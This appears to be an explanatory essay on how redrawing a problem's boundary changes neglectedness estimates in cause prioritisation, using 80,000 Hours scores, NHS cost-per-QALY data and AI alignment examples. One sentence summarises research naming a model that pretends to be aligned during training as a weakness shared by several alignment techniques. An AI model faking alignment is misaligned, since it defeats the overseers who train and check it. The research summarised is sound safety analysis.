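# How the definition of a problem changes judgments of how neglected it is

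## How current spending enters a judgment of priority

When people compare the world's problems to decide where money or work would do the most good, they call a problem neglected if few resources go to it. Counting those resources requires a rule for which harms, tasks and spending belong to the problem.

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety that tries to understand goal-directed systems almost exclusively through mathematics. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes the work as reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. A researcher doing this same work counts as one of a few people if the problem is defined as agent foundations, one of a few hundred if it is technical AI safety, and one of more than a thousand if it is AI safety as a whole, including policy work.

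The size of the field matters because grantmakers and career advisers use the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework to rank problems, and that framework divides by the field's size.

### From three criteria to a formula

Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. He was then at GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell Labs later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

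The early version of this judgment used no arithmetic. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), Karnofsky considered how much people would gain from a policy victory in each candidate field (importance), how likely a victory was (tractability), and how much of the existing advocacy already pushed toward similar goals (crowdedness). GiveWell thought it could distinguish an enormously important policy area from a reasonably important one, but was not very confident even of that, so it looked for causes that clearly stood out on one criterion and did well on the others. Crowdedness could not be reduced to a single figure either, because a policy field could have a great deal of academic research but little think-tank work.

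In December 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, worked out a formula for the value of an extra dollar spent on a research problem of unknown difficulty. The formula is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, z is the total that people have invested so far, and k is a constant that reflects the chance of success. B corresponds to importance, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce these three criteria, and took the match as some evidence that the informal framework was sound.

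80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, built its own version on this work. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines each factor so that it can be a ratio:

- **Importance**, which 80,000 Hours calls scale, is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. As a ratio it is good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved.
- **Tractability**, or solvability, is the share of the problem that one would expect a doubling of resources to solve. As a ratio it is percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources.
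- **Neglectedness** is the proportional increase in resources that one extra dollar or worker brings. As a ratio it is percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar, which comes to one divided by current resources.

Multiplied together, they give:

(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

When we multiply the three ratios, the percentage solved cancels between the first and second, and the percentage increase in resources cancels between the second and third. The product is the marginal value of work on the problem, meaning the good that the next dollar or worker does.

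The cancelling is algebra and works for any problem. It is useful only if tractability stays roughly the same as a field grows, which is an assumption about how returns change as resources increase. If the assumption holds, a person can estimate tractability once and then only has to count resources.

### Logarithmic returns

Returns are logarithmic when every doubling of resources yields the same additional benefit. Going from $1 million to $2 million then does as much good as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. Each doubling costs twice as much as the last, so the good done per dollar halves each time. Marginal value is therefore inversely proportional to resources.

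In symbols, let R be current resources and T the share of the problem that a doubling solves. The share solved so far is a constant plus T × log₂R, and the slope of that curve is T ÷ (R × ln 2), or about 1.44 × T/R. The 1.44 is the same for every problem, so it drops out of any comparison, and the average over a whole doubling is exactly T/R. Up to that constant,

marginal value = importance × tractability ÷ current resources.

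The assumption that returns diminish has fair support. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* cites an estimate that vaccinating more children in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have cost about $300 per life saved, at 2025 prices. Other funders have since taken up those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life. This tenfold rise fits the idea that people take the best opportunities first, but it does not establish the exact curve. 80,000 Hours thinks a logarithmic curve is the most plausible, but allows that returns may diminish faster or slightly slower.

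Cotton-Barratt's "law of logarithmic returns" also offers a theoretical case for research fields, which assumes that the difficulty of their problems varies over several orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt expected the approximation to be weakest near the beginning and end of a field. 80,000 Hours adds that returns can sometimes increase while fewer than a hundred people work on an issue. That caveat would apply to agent foundations, which has few people, but not to AI safety, which has a thousand. For problems with constant or increasing returns, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a factor for how existing work changes the value of additional work.

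### One example, in dollars and in points

Suppose that two diseases each cause the loss of 10 million years of healthy life worldwide every year, and that doubling the effort against either would solve 10% of the problem. The world spends $1 billion a year on one and $10 billion on the other.

Doubling the smaller budget costs $1 billion and saves 1 million healthy years, or $1,000 per healthy year. Doubling the larger budget costs $10 billion and saves the same 1 million years, or $10,000 per healthy year. Importance and tractability are equal, so the tenfold difference comes from current spending. The three ratios give the same result for the smaller budget. Each percentage point solved is worth 100,000 healthy years, each 1% of extra resources solves 0.1 of a point, and one dollar is a 0.0000001% increase. The product is 0.001 healthy years per dollar, or $1,000 per healthy year.

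This advantage shrinks if funders spend more on the cheaper disease. Doubling its budget a second time costs $2 billion, and a third time $4 billion, for the same million years each time. By the time its budget reaches $10 billion, it no longer has an advantage over the other disease.

80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale because they differ by such large factors. A difference of two points means a factor of ten. The scores for neglectedness are as follows.

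| Score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million |

A problem gets 8 points for solvability if doubling the effort would solve all of it, 6 if it would solve 10%, and so on down to 0 for 0.01%. Scores for scale run from 0 to 16, and a problem gets 10 if solving it would save 10 million years of healthy life each year.

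The scores are logarithmic, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. The disease with the smaller budget gets 10 + 6 + 4 = 20, and the other gets 18. By 80,000 Hours' conversion, a total of 20 means that one extra person saves about 100 healthy years annually. Calculating in dollars gives the same result. The table lists $1 billion alongside 10,000 staff, or $100,000 per worker, and at $1,000 per healthy year, $100,000 buys 100 healthy years.

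80,000 Hours advises readers to take the totals with "a lot of salt". It treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call, and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is four or more. The two diseases are two points apart, so their ranking would be a close call.

Coefficient Giving uses the criteria more loosely, as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness, but the spending figure can still make a large difference. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* notes that cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis and attracts roughly a hundred times the research funding (over $80 billion a year, against $800 million). If doubling research would solve the same share of each problem, the formula makes an extra dollar for tuberculosis worth about twelve times as much as an extra dollar for cancer, measured in deaths. That is a large assumption, and the funder does not do this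 calculation. It now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago, and it will enter a crowded field when the problem is important enough.

### What goes into the count

In Cotton-Barratt's model, a wrong guess about how hard a problem is seldom changes the result by more than a factor of ten or so, because difficulty enters the model as a logarithm. This limits the effect of errors in tractability, which looks like the factor most open to guesswork of the three because it requires a forecast of difficulty. The essay's example is nuclear fusion, with assumed spending of $5 billion a year, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times what it has spent so far. The value of an extra dollar is then (1,000 ÷ 5) × (0.5 ÷ ln 100), or about $22. If the even chance instead arrives only after ten thousand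 times the spending to date, a hundredfold difference, the value halves to about $11.

Nothing similar reduces the effect of an error in current spending. If the $5 billion figure is wrong by a factor of a hundred and the other inputs stay the same, the answer is wrong by the same factor.

The spending figure for a problem depends on which effort is counted, since much of the effort that helps comes from people working on something else. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. Few institutes study how to prevent its causes, but ordinary biomedical research, which has far more money, has probably produced most of the progress. 80,000 Hours usually counts only "direct" effort, by groups that consciously aim at the problem. It accounts for the rest when it scores solvability, reasoning that doubling direct effort will achieve less if others have already tried many of the promising approaches.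 This works as long as whoever scores solvability remembers to consider the effort that the spending figure left out.

Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, explains that the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy tries to total the "relevant" spending on an issue, though he acknowledges that the word is hard to define precisely. The total includes money that reaches the problem through channels the funder might itself use, and typically excludes private investment and basic research. Under that rule, work against lead poisoning in poorer countries received about $10–15 million a year. Oehlsen puts philanthropic spending at 45 cents for each year of healthy life lost to lead, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria or tuberculosis. Including basic research on how lead harms the body would raise the figure for lead, but the gap with malaria is so wide that it might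 well remain if the same rule were applied to both.

The judgment also depends on the period over which spending is counted. A mosquito net lasts about two years, so the value of buying another depends on how many others funders are buying in the same period. A vaccine has to be discovered only once, so the relevant total is everything spent on the research since it began. The two totals can differ greatly. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, a field whose spending has grown steadily at 10% a year has spent eleven times its current annual budget in total.

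80,000 Hours tells its readers to fix a problem's scope before they score it. Someone assessing global health would first decide which diseases it includes, and whether it covers middle-income countries or only the poorest. The scope must then stay the same for every factor, especially scale and neglectedness, because the result depends on the ratio between them. Even when the scope is consistent, a well-chosen narrow problem tends to score higher than a broad one. Malaria, for example, will look more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health. 80,000 Hours sees nothing wrong with that result in itself, but warns that a motivated person could raise or lower a problem's score by redefining it.

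Consistency alone does not determine which scope to choose. In the table's staff column, a field of ten people scores 10 for neglectedness and a field of a thousand scores 6. The researcher in agent foundations can gain or lose four points by relabelling the same work, as large a gap as 80,000 Hours asks for before it trusts a ranking. The label changes the other factors too. Solving the whole of AI safety would be worth more than solving agent foundations, and doubling the effort might solve a different share of each. The spending figure changes with the boundary, but the estimated value of one more researcher changes only if the differences in importance and tractability don't cancel this out.

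## When redrawing the boundary leaves the value of a dollar unchanged

Redrawing a problem's boundary changes its importance, tractability and neglectedness, but these changes cancel exactly if the problem is a sum of independent parts and funders have divided the money among them optimally. If they have divided it badly, the estimate for the whole problem is an average over its parts, and a donor who can choose a part may do much better or worse than that average.

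### The best way to divide a budget

Suppose that a problem consists of several parts, each worth solving for its own sake, and that work on one part doesn't change the value of work on another. Returns in each part are logarithmic. If funders spend Rᵢ on part i, the good done there, up to a constant, is

aᵢ ln Rᵢ

where ln is the natural logarithm and aᵢ is a fixed number for each part. Doubling the budget of part i yields aᵢ × ln 2, which equals importance × tractability, so aᵢ is just the product of those two factors, multiplied by 1.44. The marginal value of spending on the part is the slope of the curve, aᵢ/Rᵢ.

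Write A for the sum of all the aᵢ and R for total spending. If a dollar does more good in part 1 than in part 2, funders gain by moving a dollar from part 2 to part 1. Each such move lowers the marginal value in part 1 and raises it in part 2, so the gap closes. Funders have nothing left to gain once every part has the same marginal value, which we can call m. Then aᵢ/Rᵢ = m, so Rᵢ = aᵢ/m. Adding up the budgets gives R = A/m, which means that m = A/R and

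Rᵢ = aᵢR/A.

Under the best allocation, then, each part's share of the money equals its share of A, and a dollar is worth A/R in every part.

The whole problem has the same marginal value. Substituting these budgets into the sum of the aᵢ ln Rᵢ gives A ln R plus a constant, and the slope of that curve is A/R. An extra dollar therefore has the same value whether an analyst draws the boundary around one part, a group of parts or everything.

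A part that accounts for 1% of A receives 1% of the money, so it looks a hundred times as neglected as the whole. Doubling its budget also does a hundredth as much good as doubling the whole budget. In general, a part's neglectedness rises by the same factor by which its importance and tractability, taken together, fall. On 80,000 Hours' scale, the part gains four points for neglectedness and loses four across the other two factors. The same would be true for the researcher who relabels AI safety work as agent foundations, if agent foundations were an independent part of AI safety and the field had divided its people in the best way.

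The rule of dividing money in proportion to aᵢ also appears in work on research fields. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many separate problems with known benefits and unknown difficulties. He conjectures that researchers should work on all of them in parallel, with resources in proportion to the benefits. His formula for a single problem, kB/z, implies the same division. If k is the same for every problem, kB/z is equal across problems only when past spending z is proportional to the benefit B.

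### When funders have not divided it in the best way

Few fields have a single planner who moves money until every part is equally good at the margin. Without that assumption the marginal values aᵢ/Rᵢ can differ from part to part. But A/R still has a meaning. Weight each part's marginal value by its share of total spending, Rᵢ/R, and add up:

sum of (Rᵢ/R) × (aᵢ/Rᵢ) = sum of aᵢ/R = A/R

Each Rᵢ cancels. The estimate for the whole problem is therefore the average of the parts' marginal values, weighted by how much funders already spend on each. This average is the value of an extra dollar split among the parts in proportion to current spending.

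Here is an example with two parts. Spending is in thousands of dollars and the good done is in years of healthy life.

| | a | Spending | Share of spending | Healthy years per extra $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 60 | 900 | 90% | 0.067 |
| Second part | 40 | 100 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Whole problem | 100 | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1 |

The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.067 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.1, which is also 100 ÷ 1,000. A healthy year costs $15,000 in the first part, $2,500 in the second, and $10,000 if the money is spread as before.

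Redrawing the boundary does change the estimate here. The second part has a tenth of the spending and 40% of A, so narrowing the boundary to it makes the problem look ten times as neglected but reduces the value of doubling spending by a factor of only 2.5. The estimate therefore rises fourfold. Narrowing the boundary to the first part lowers the estimate by a third. In general, a part's marginal value equals that of the whole multiplied by the ratio of the part's share of A to its share of spending, so the two values are equal only when the shares match.

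This explains why, as 80,000 Hours observed, malaria can look more pressing than global health without anyone making an error. Unless every part of a field is equally good, at least one part is better than the average. A part's share of spending limits how much better it can be. A part with half of the money can be at most twice as good as the average, because at that point it would already account for all of A. A part with 1% of the money could be up to a hundred times as good, but only if everything else in the field were nearly worthless at the margin. The fourfold advantage in the example is only 1.2 points on 80,000 Hours' scale, well within the range it treats as a close call.

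The whole problem would still have a figure of 0.1 if funders had divided the money perfectly, with $600,000 for the first part and $400,000 for the second. A/R therefore doesn't show whether a field spends its money well. If the proportions stay fixed, bad allocation lowers the total good done by the same amount whatever the size of the budget. In the example, moving $300,000 from the first part to the second would gain about 31 healthy years without any new money. To gain as much while keeping the old proportions, funders would have to raise total spending by about $365,000.

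### Why the parts might differ

A gap between parts may arise because existing funders want different things. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) models a society that moves resources among investments until each one it funds is equally efficient by society's values. Someone who cares about one output K times as much as society does should then expect K times the return from paying for it, all else equal. For example, a person who cares about animal suffering ten times as much as the average person would find work against it about ten times as effective as other investments.

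The two-part example fits this model. A split of 900 to 100 is best for funders whose weights are 90 and 10. A donor whose weights are 60 and 40 cares two-thirds as much as they do about the first part and four times as much about the second. Four is six times two-thirds, just as 0.4 is six times 0.067. Judged by the donor's values, a dollar therefore does six times as much good in the second part as in the first, even though the funders have made no mistake judged by their own.

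The gap could also come from a factual disagreement, and then the donor may be the one who is wrong. The existing split is some evidence about what each part can achieve, at least if the people who chose it were informed and shared the donor's goals. 80,000 Hours cautions that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect an area for bad reasons. But it thinks such reasons are common, and it gives society's low regard for future generations as a major one.

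80,000 Hours presented the K-fold result as research notes and was unsure how much weight to give it. The result holds for options that society is almost willing to fund, but not necessarily for options that society doesn't seriously consider, which may be arbitrarily bad. The relevant comparison is also with the marginal funder, the person who cares least about a cause among those who still find it worth paying for. That person may care a good deal more than the average citizen.

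### A measured case from the English health service

Health economists have estimated both the average and its parts for the budget of England's National Health Service (NHS). The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether new treatments are worth their cost to the NHS. When NICE approves an expensive treatment, local health bodies have to cut something else to pay for it. NICE therefore needs to know how much health patients lose when the NHS has a given sum less to spend on other care.

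Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Methods for the estimation of the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, estimated this from differences in spending and death rates among the 152 local bodies that then paid for care. They divided the budget into 23 disease categories, estimated how a change in total spending would alter spending on each, and estimated the resulting effect on health. They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health or its equivalent. Their central estimate for the whole service was £12,936 per QALY, while NICE was using a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000.

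The average of £12,936 per QALY combines categories of spending with very different costs per QALY. Eleven categories in which the researchers could estimate effects on mortality took half of any change in spending and accounted for 78% of the effect on health, at roughly £8,300 per QALY. The other twelve accounted for the remaining 22%, at roughly £29,400 per QALY. An extra £100,000 therefore buys about 12 QALYs in the first group and 3.4 in the second. The average of these is about 7.7, which corresponds to £12,936 per QALY. Averaging the two costs per QALY instead would give about £18,900, which is wrong because spending shares are the right weights for QALYs per pound, not pounds per QALY.

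An analyst who averages the costs instead has to weight them by health gained. *Willingness to pay for new medicines*, which compares NICE with its German counterpart IQWiG, describes a threshold for the whole system as an average of the cost-effectiveness ratios of different therapeutic areas, weighted by both the number of patients treated and the size of their health gains. With weights of 78% and 22%, the two costs above again average £12,936.

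Claxton and colleagues' weights are shares of the *change* in spending, which need not match the shares of existing spending. If a body raises its total budget by 1% and spending on every category rises by 1%, the two sets of weights are identical. Figures in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* (Zamora and Towse, 2023) suggest that spending rises roughly in proportion to the total for some diseases but not for others. In estimates for 2012–13, a 1% rise in total spending went with a rise of 1.03% for cancer, 1.29% for circulatory disease and 0.73% for musculoskeletal conditions. The correct average for an extra pound weights each category by the share of that pound it will receive, and A/R is the special case in which those shares match the shares of existing spending.

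The shares can also depend on whether a budget is rising or falling. Claxton and colleagues found larger health effects in areas under financial pressure, where cuts were more likely, and concluded that their central figure probably understates the health that a costly new treatment displaces. Between 2007 and 2008, real spending rose by 2% and the cost per QALY fell by 8%, whereas the formula with fixed values of a would predict a small rise. The researchers attribute the fall to changes in productivity and to extra money going toward more valuable categories, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from small differences between years.

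### Who should use which figure

NICE can't choose which services local bodies will cut, so the figure for the whole service is the right one for its decisions. Claxton and colleagues apply it to ranibizumab, a drug for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Approving the drug at its original price would have cost up to £80 million a year. At £12,936 per QALY, that would have displaced about 6,184 QALYs elsewhere and led to 411 additional deaths. Even if finding the £80 million some other way would have done less harm, the calculation would be the same, because NICE had no power to require it.

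A donor is in the same position when giving to a fund that divides gifts roughly as the field already divides its money, or when urging a government to raise a total budget that others will divide. In the two-part example, such a donor should expect 0.1 healthy years per $1,000.

A donor who can choose which part to fund should use the figure for that part. With less than $500,000 to give, this donor should put it all into the second part, where the first $1,000 buys 0.4 healthy years. By $500,000, the return falls to 0.067 healthy years per $1,000, the same as in the first part. Any further money should be split 60 to 40 between the two parts. Giving the first $500,000 to the second part gains about 72 healthy years, compared with 41 if the donor divides it in the existing proportions. For a group large enough to change marginal returns this much, 80,000 Hours recommends working out the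 ideal allocation of people across issues and the direction in which the current allocation should shift.

The choice between two fields works the same way. Someone who will go on to pick a part of either field should compare the best available part of each. Comparing averages could lead them to the wrong field, because a mediocre field may contain one excellent part. *Evaluation Frameworks* recommends the three factors only for a rough overview of a cause. It argues that once people know enough about particular interventions to estimate the marginal impact directly, they should use that estimate instead.

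The case for the narrow figure depends on being able to estimate it, which is often harder than estimating the figure for the whole problem. Suppose an analyst has overlooked $100,000 of spending on the second part. The true marginal value there is 0.2, half the analyst's estimate, while the figure for the whole problem drops only from 0.1 to 0.091. 80,000 Hours guards against such errors by assuming that any problem, however obscure, receives at least $1 million unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise.

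The health service estimates have the same weakness. Zamora and Towse compare three studies that used related methods. The estimated cost per QALY is £5,480, £256,924 and £2,312 for neurological disease, and £12,936, £14,410 and £9,892 for the whole service. Zamora and Towse regard the apparent agreement on the whole-service figure as an artefact of averaging. They also dispute the figure itself. Claxton and colleagues assumed that a person whose death is averted gains 4.5 years of life on average, and if the gain is only two years, the central estimate rises to £29,314. An average can therefore vary less than its parts and still be badly wrong if all the estimates share a doubtful assumption.

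A local health body that took the estimates at face value would move money from cancer, at £16,997 per QALY, to respiratory disease, at £1,998. That may well be the right direction, but the size of the advantage is much less certain than those figures suggest. When someone picks a part because it has the best figure, error is especially likely to explain some of its lead.

### Large increases, and work that belongs to no single part

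When a field's budget grows a lot, how funders divide the new money matters even if they divided the old money perfectly. Suppose a field has ten parts, one with a = 91 and nine with a = 1 each, and funders have divided a budget of $1 million in the best way. The large part gets $910,000 and each small one gets $10,000. The first extra dollar does the same good wherever it goes. But if funders then double the budget and divide the second million equally among the parts, they gain about 31 healthy years, compared with 69 if they divide it in the best way.

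The usual estimate for a broad field assumes the better of these results, because analysts who ask how much of the problem doubling its funding would solve tend to imagine sensible spending. If new money is likely to be distributed at random across the field, they should expect less, even though every part has an ordinary logarithmic curve. If all the new money will clearly go to the single most promising part, there is little reason to analyse the whole field, since that part's own figures are enough.

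The one good reason to keep the wide boundary is that some work helps the whole area at once. Someone who looks across all the parts may notice a strategy that specialists in each part would miss, or find a project that speeds up several parts. In the two-part example, a study that persuaded funders to move $300,000 from the first part to the second would add 31 healthy years, a benefit that neither part's marginal value includes. If the study cost less than about $365,000, funding it would do more good than spreading the same amount over the field.

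Only the cross-cutting work inside the wide boundary has this leverage. Extra money for the first part still buys 0.067 healthy years per $1,000, however useful a study of the whole field might be. The comparison is therefore clearer if we treat the cross-cutting work as a separate part, with its own spending and expected benefits, and compare that with the alternatives. Such work is often a small fraction of the work done under the wide label, so it may be far more neglected than the field as a whole. It also changes the value of work in the other parts, which violates the assumption of independence that made the boundaries interchangeable.

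## Parts of a problem, rival approaches and pieces that are needed together

Malaria is part of global health, and agent foundations is part of AI alignment, the technical effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Spending on each narrower field also counts as spending on the wider one.

Malaria is a *part* of global health, a piece whose solution has value of its own, because ending malaria would save lives even if no one ever controlled tuberculosis. Agent foundations is an *approach* to AI safety, one way of trying to solve the problem, and it may solve all, some or none of it. A mathematical theory of goal-directed systems would add little safety if it arrived after other methods had already made AI safe.

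Narrowing a problem from global health to malaria lowers its importance, because malaria causes only some of the world's ill health. But a move from alignment to agent foundations may not lower importance at all, since a single approach might solve the whole problem. The narrower problem may then be more neglected without being less important, whereas for independent parts the two changes cancel.

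To find out how a piece of work relates to the rest of its field, we can ask what its success would be worth if all the other work succeeded, and what it would be worth if all the other work failed.

| | If the rest succeeds | If the rest fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent part | Its own value | Its own value |
| Rival approach | Nothing | The value of the whole |
| Piece the solution can't do without | The value of the whole | Nothing |

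### Three formulas and an example

Suppose that several lines of work aim at one result, worth S. Line i has a chance pᵢ of success, and an extra dollar raises that chance by pᵢ′. For now, assume that the lines succeed or fail independently.

If any one success is enough, the whole effort fails only when every line fails. The probability of that is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) and so on. An extra dollar for line i changes only one of these factors, so its marginal value is

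S × pᵢ′ × the product of (1 − pⱼ) over the other lines.

The product is the chance that all the others fail, which is the only case in which line i makes a difference.

If every line must succeed, the probability of the result is p₁ × p₂ and so on, and the marginal value is

S × pᵢ′ × the product of pⱼ over the other lines.

Line i now matters only if all the others succeed.

The lines may also draw on a shared pool of possible projects, which money for any of them uses up. For example, two teams with different names might be working through the same list of experiments. There is then a single chance of success p, which depends on total spending R, and a dollar is worth S × p′(R) whichever team receives it.

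Reliability engineers use the first two formulas to decide which component of a machine to improve. In *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, Szajowski and Średnicka (2021) consider a machine with three components that function with probabilities 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. A small improvement helps most in the least reliable component if the machine needs all three, and in the most reliable component if it needs only one.

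Suppose there are two lines of work and a result worth 100. Funders have spent $500 million on line A, which has a 0.3 chance of success, and $10 million on line B, which has a 0.1 chance. Returns are logarithmic, with p′ = 0.05/R for each line, where R is spending in millions of dollars. Each doubling of spending therefore adds about 3.5 percentage points to a line's chance of success. The two lines are about equally promising, since B would also have a chance of roughly 0.3 with $500 million.

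An extra $1 million raises B's chance by about 0.005, which would be worth 0.5 if B were the only line. When A is included, the values are as follows.

| | Extra $1m for B | Extra $1m for A | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one success is enough | 100 × 0.005 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.009 | 39 times |
| Both must succeed | 100 × 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.001 | 150 times |
| Shared pool | 100 × 0.05/510 = about 0.01 | about 0.01 | Equal |

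B has a fiftieth of A's budget. If the two are rivals, B's advantage is a little less than fifty, because A is more likely to make B unnecessary than the reverse. If both must succeed, the advantage is three times larger than the budget ratio, because B is less likely to succeed than A. If they share a pool, B has no advantage.

Suppose funders raise A's budget tenfold, to $5 billion, which lifts A's chance of success to about 0.42. An extra $1 million for B is then worth 0.29 if the lines are rivals (down by a sixth), 0.21 if both must succeed (up by more than a third) and 0.001 if they share a pool (down to a tenth of its earlier value).

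The wide total is therefore the right denominator for B only when spending on A uses up B's opportunities. In the other two cases we should divide by B's own budget, and A's spending matters only because it affects A's chance of success. If an extra $1 million were split between the rivals in proportion to their current budgets, it would be worth about 0.016, which is 22 times less than if it all went to B.

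Agent foundations could fit any of the three cases. It is a rival approach if mathematical theory and better training methods are separate routes to safe AI. If training methods can't work until someone understands what they should aim for, alignment needs both. If other alignment researchers would soon have the same ideas under another name, both groups should be counted as working on the same problem. Someone who counts ten researchers in agent foundations and a thousand in the rest of alignment still has to decide which case applies before using those counts to estimate the value of one more researcher.

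### Approaches that fail together

The formulas assume that the lines fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025) examine this assumption for alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, where they treat each technique as a protection meant to be enough alone. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them would add no protection.

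Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model that pretends to be aligned during training. Three techniques that fit easily into current practice share almost all their weaknesses. They train a model on human ratings, on ratings from another AI, or under the supervision of a weaker system. Debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly, complement each other better. Dung and Mai think this pair would avoid almost all seven problems if developers could combine them. They base these judgments on theory and call them exploratory.

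In the example, an extra $1 million for B can be worth anywhere from 0 to 0.5, depending on how the outcomes of A and B are correlated. The money raises B's chance of success by 0.005, but because A and B are rivals, this counts only in cases where A fails. If the outcomes are independent, 70% of the increase falls in those cases, so the money is worth 0.35. It is worth nothing if the whole increase falls in cases where A succeeds, and the full 0.5 if the whole increase falls in cases where A fails. For this reason, Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that resembles existing techniques. A small budget is at most a weak sign that an approach has unusual weaknesses, because a slight variation on a popular method can also have a small budget.

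Defences against human extinction have the same structure as rival approaches, because any one of them is enough if it succeeds. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides them into preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it if it does. The probability of extinction is c × g × e, where c is the chance that a risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past the response, and e the chance that it then kills everyone. Because g and e are conditional on the earlier failures, the product is correct even if the defences tend to fail together.

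Reducing c by 0.1 reduces the probability of extinction by 0.1 × g × e, so prevention helps most when the other two layers are weak. Halving any of the three factors halves the total. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore suggest asking which factor people can halve the most times with a given amount of money. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and very hard to lower, so they would spend on deflecting the asteroid and securing food instead. Work on lowering g for asteroids is therefore neglected for a good reason. They leave out cases in which strengthening one layer weakens another, as when travel restrictions during a pandemic slow research on a treatment.

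### Judging solutions instead of problems

Neglectedness usually refers to a problem. In *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, Linsefors and Ace (2023) propose asking instead how many people or dollars go to a particular solution. They point out that 80,000 Hours illustrated neglectedness with mass immunisation of children, which is a solution to the problem of disease. If donors spent as much on disease as they do now, but on less effective things, disease would be no more neglected than it is today, yet immunisation would be an excellent opportunity.

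Every solution also creates a new problem. Once people decide on mass immunisation, they have to work out how to deliver vaccines and persuade parents who distrust them. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a similar observation in reply to Linsefors and Ace. He described causes as clusters of solutions, and gave a chain from international development to global health, malaria, malaria nets and then nets in a particular village. People can draw the line between problem and solution at any point along this chain.

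Todd's chain mixes two kinds of step. The step from global health to malaria goes from a whole to a part, and so does the step from nets to nets in one village, since those nets protect that village whatever happens elsewhere. The step from malaria to nets goes from a problem to an approach. Another reply in the discussion of *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gives the example of a cash transfer programme for a billion people, split into towns of a thousand, where the changes in impact and neglectedness cancel. They cancel for towns, which are parts, but would not generally cancel if the programme were split into rival approaches.

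One of Linsefors and Ace's examples fits the formula for rivals well. Funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter. Only a small fraction goes to coping with a nuclear winter, for instance through research by the organisation ALLFED on foods that don't depend on sunlight. Diplomats who prevent wars don't use up ALLFED's research opportunities, so their budget doesn't belong in the denominator. But as a reader objected, making nuclear war less likely also makes ALLFED's work less likely to be useful. If diplomacy halves the chance of war, it halves the value of preparing for one, however much the diplomacy costs.

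Their climate example is weaker. Linsefors and Ace say that climate change as a whole isn't neglected, but that preserving rainforests seems to be one of the most effective responses and only "a lonely few organizations", such as Cool Earth, work on it. A commenter called jackva replied that this was "very wrong empirically", because hardly anything in climate philanthropy receives as much money as natural solutions, and recalled that conservation philanthropy is larger than all of climate philanthropy. Conservation groups may protect a forest for their own reasons, but Cool Earth can't then protect it again, so the groups' spending belongs in the count. The general argument still holds, as jackva accepted, but the example shows how easily someone can miss most of the money by counting only the organisations that describe their work in the same terms.

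Linsefors and Ace admit that solutions are harder to list than problems, because there are more of them and nobody can list the ones that no one has thought of yet. They also admit that the neglectedness of a solution no longer corresponds neatly to the scale and solvability of the problem. For example, a donor can't tell from the size of climate change how much of it forest protection could prevent. They still think people should pay more attention to neglected solutions, so that fewer good ones go unnoticed.

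Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, added that a neglected solution to a crowded problem is more likely to be neglected for a reason, because more people have had the chance to try it. DirectedEvolution works in biotechnology and was interviewing at a start-up that uses aptamers, which recognise particular molecules. The start-up has almost no competitors in making aptamer sensors but a great many in selling laboratory tests. If customers only want a test that works, its prospects are better judged by looking at everyone who sells laboratory tests, because they are all competing for the same sales.

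People disagree about how much the choice of solution matters compared with the choice of problem. Carl Shulman, replying in the same discussion, attributed most of the advantage of malaria nets to the fact that they help the global poor. By the estimates he cited, giving poor people cash does about 100 times as much direct good as consumption in rich countries, and nets do more than 1,000 times as much. On those figures, choosing whom to help contributes a factor of 100, and choosing nets over cash contributes a factor of ten or more. A commenter called Arepo countered that, by some estimates, nets and HIV drugs differ by a factor of 100, though both help the global poor. In either case, the choice of solution matters enough to outweigh a difference of a few points between two problems on 80,000 Hours' scale.

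### The most that an approach can solve

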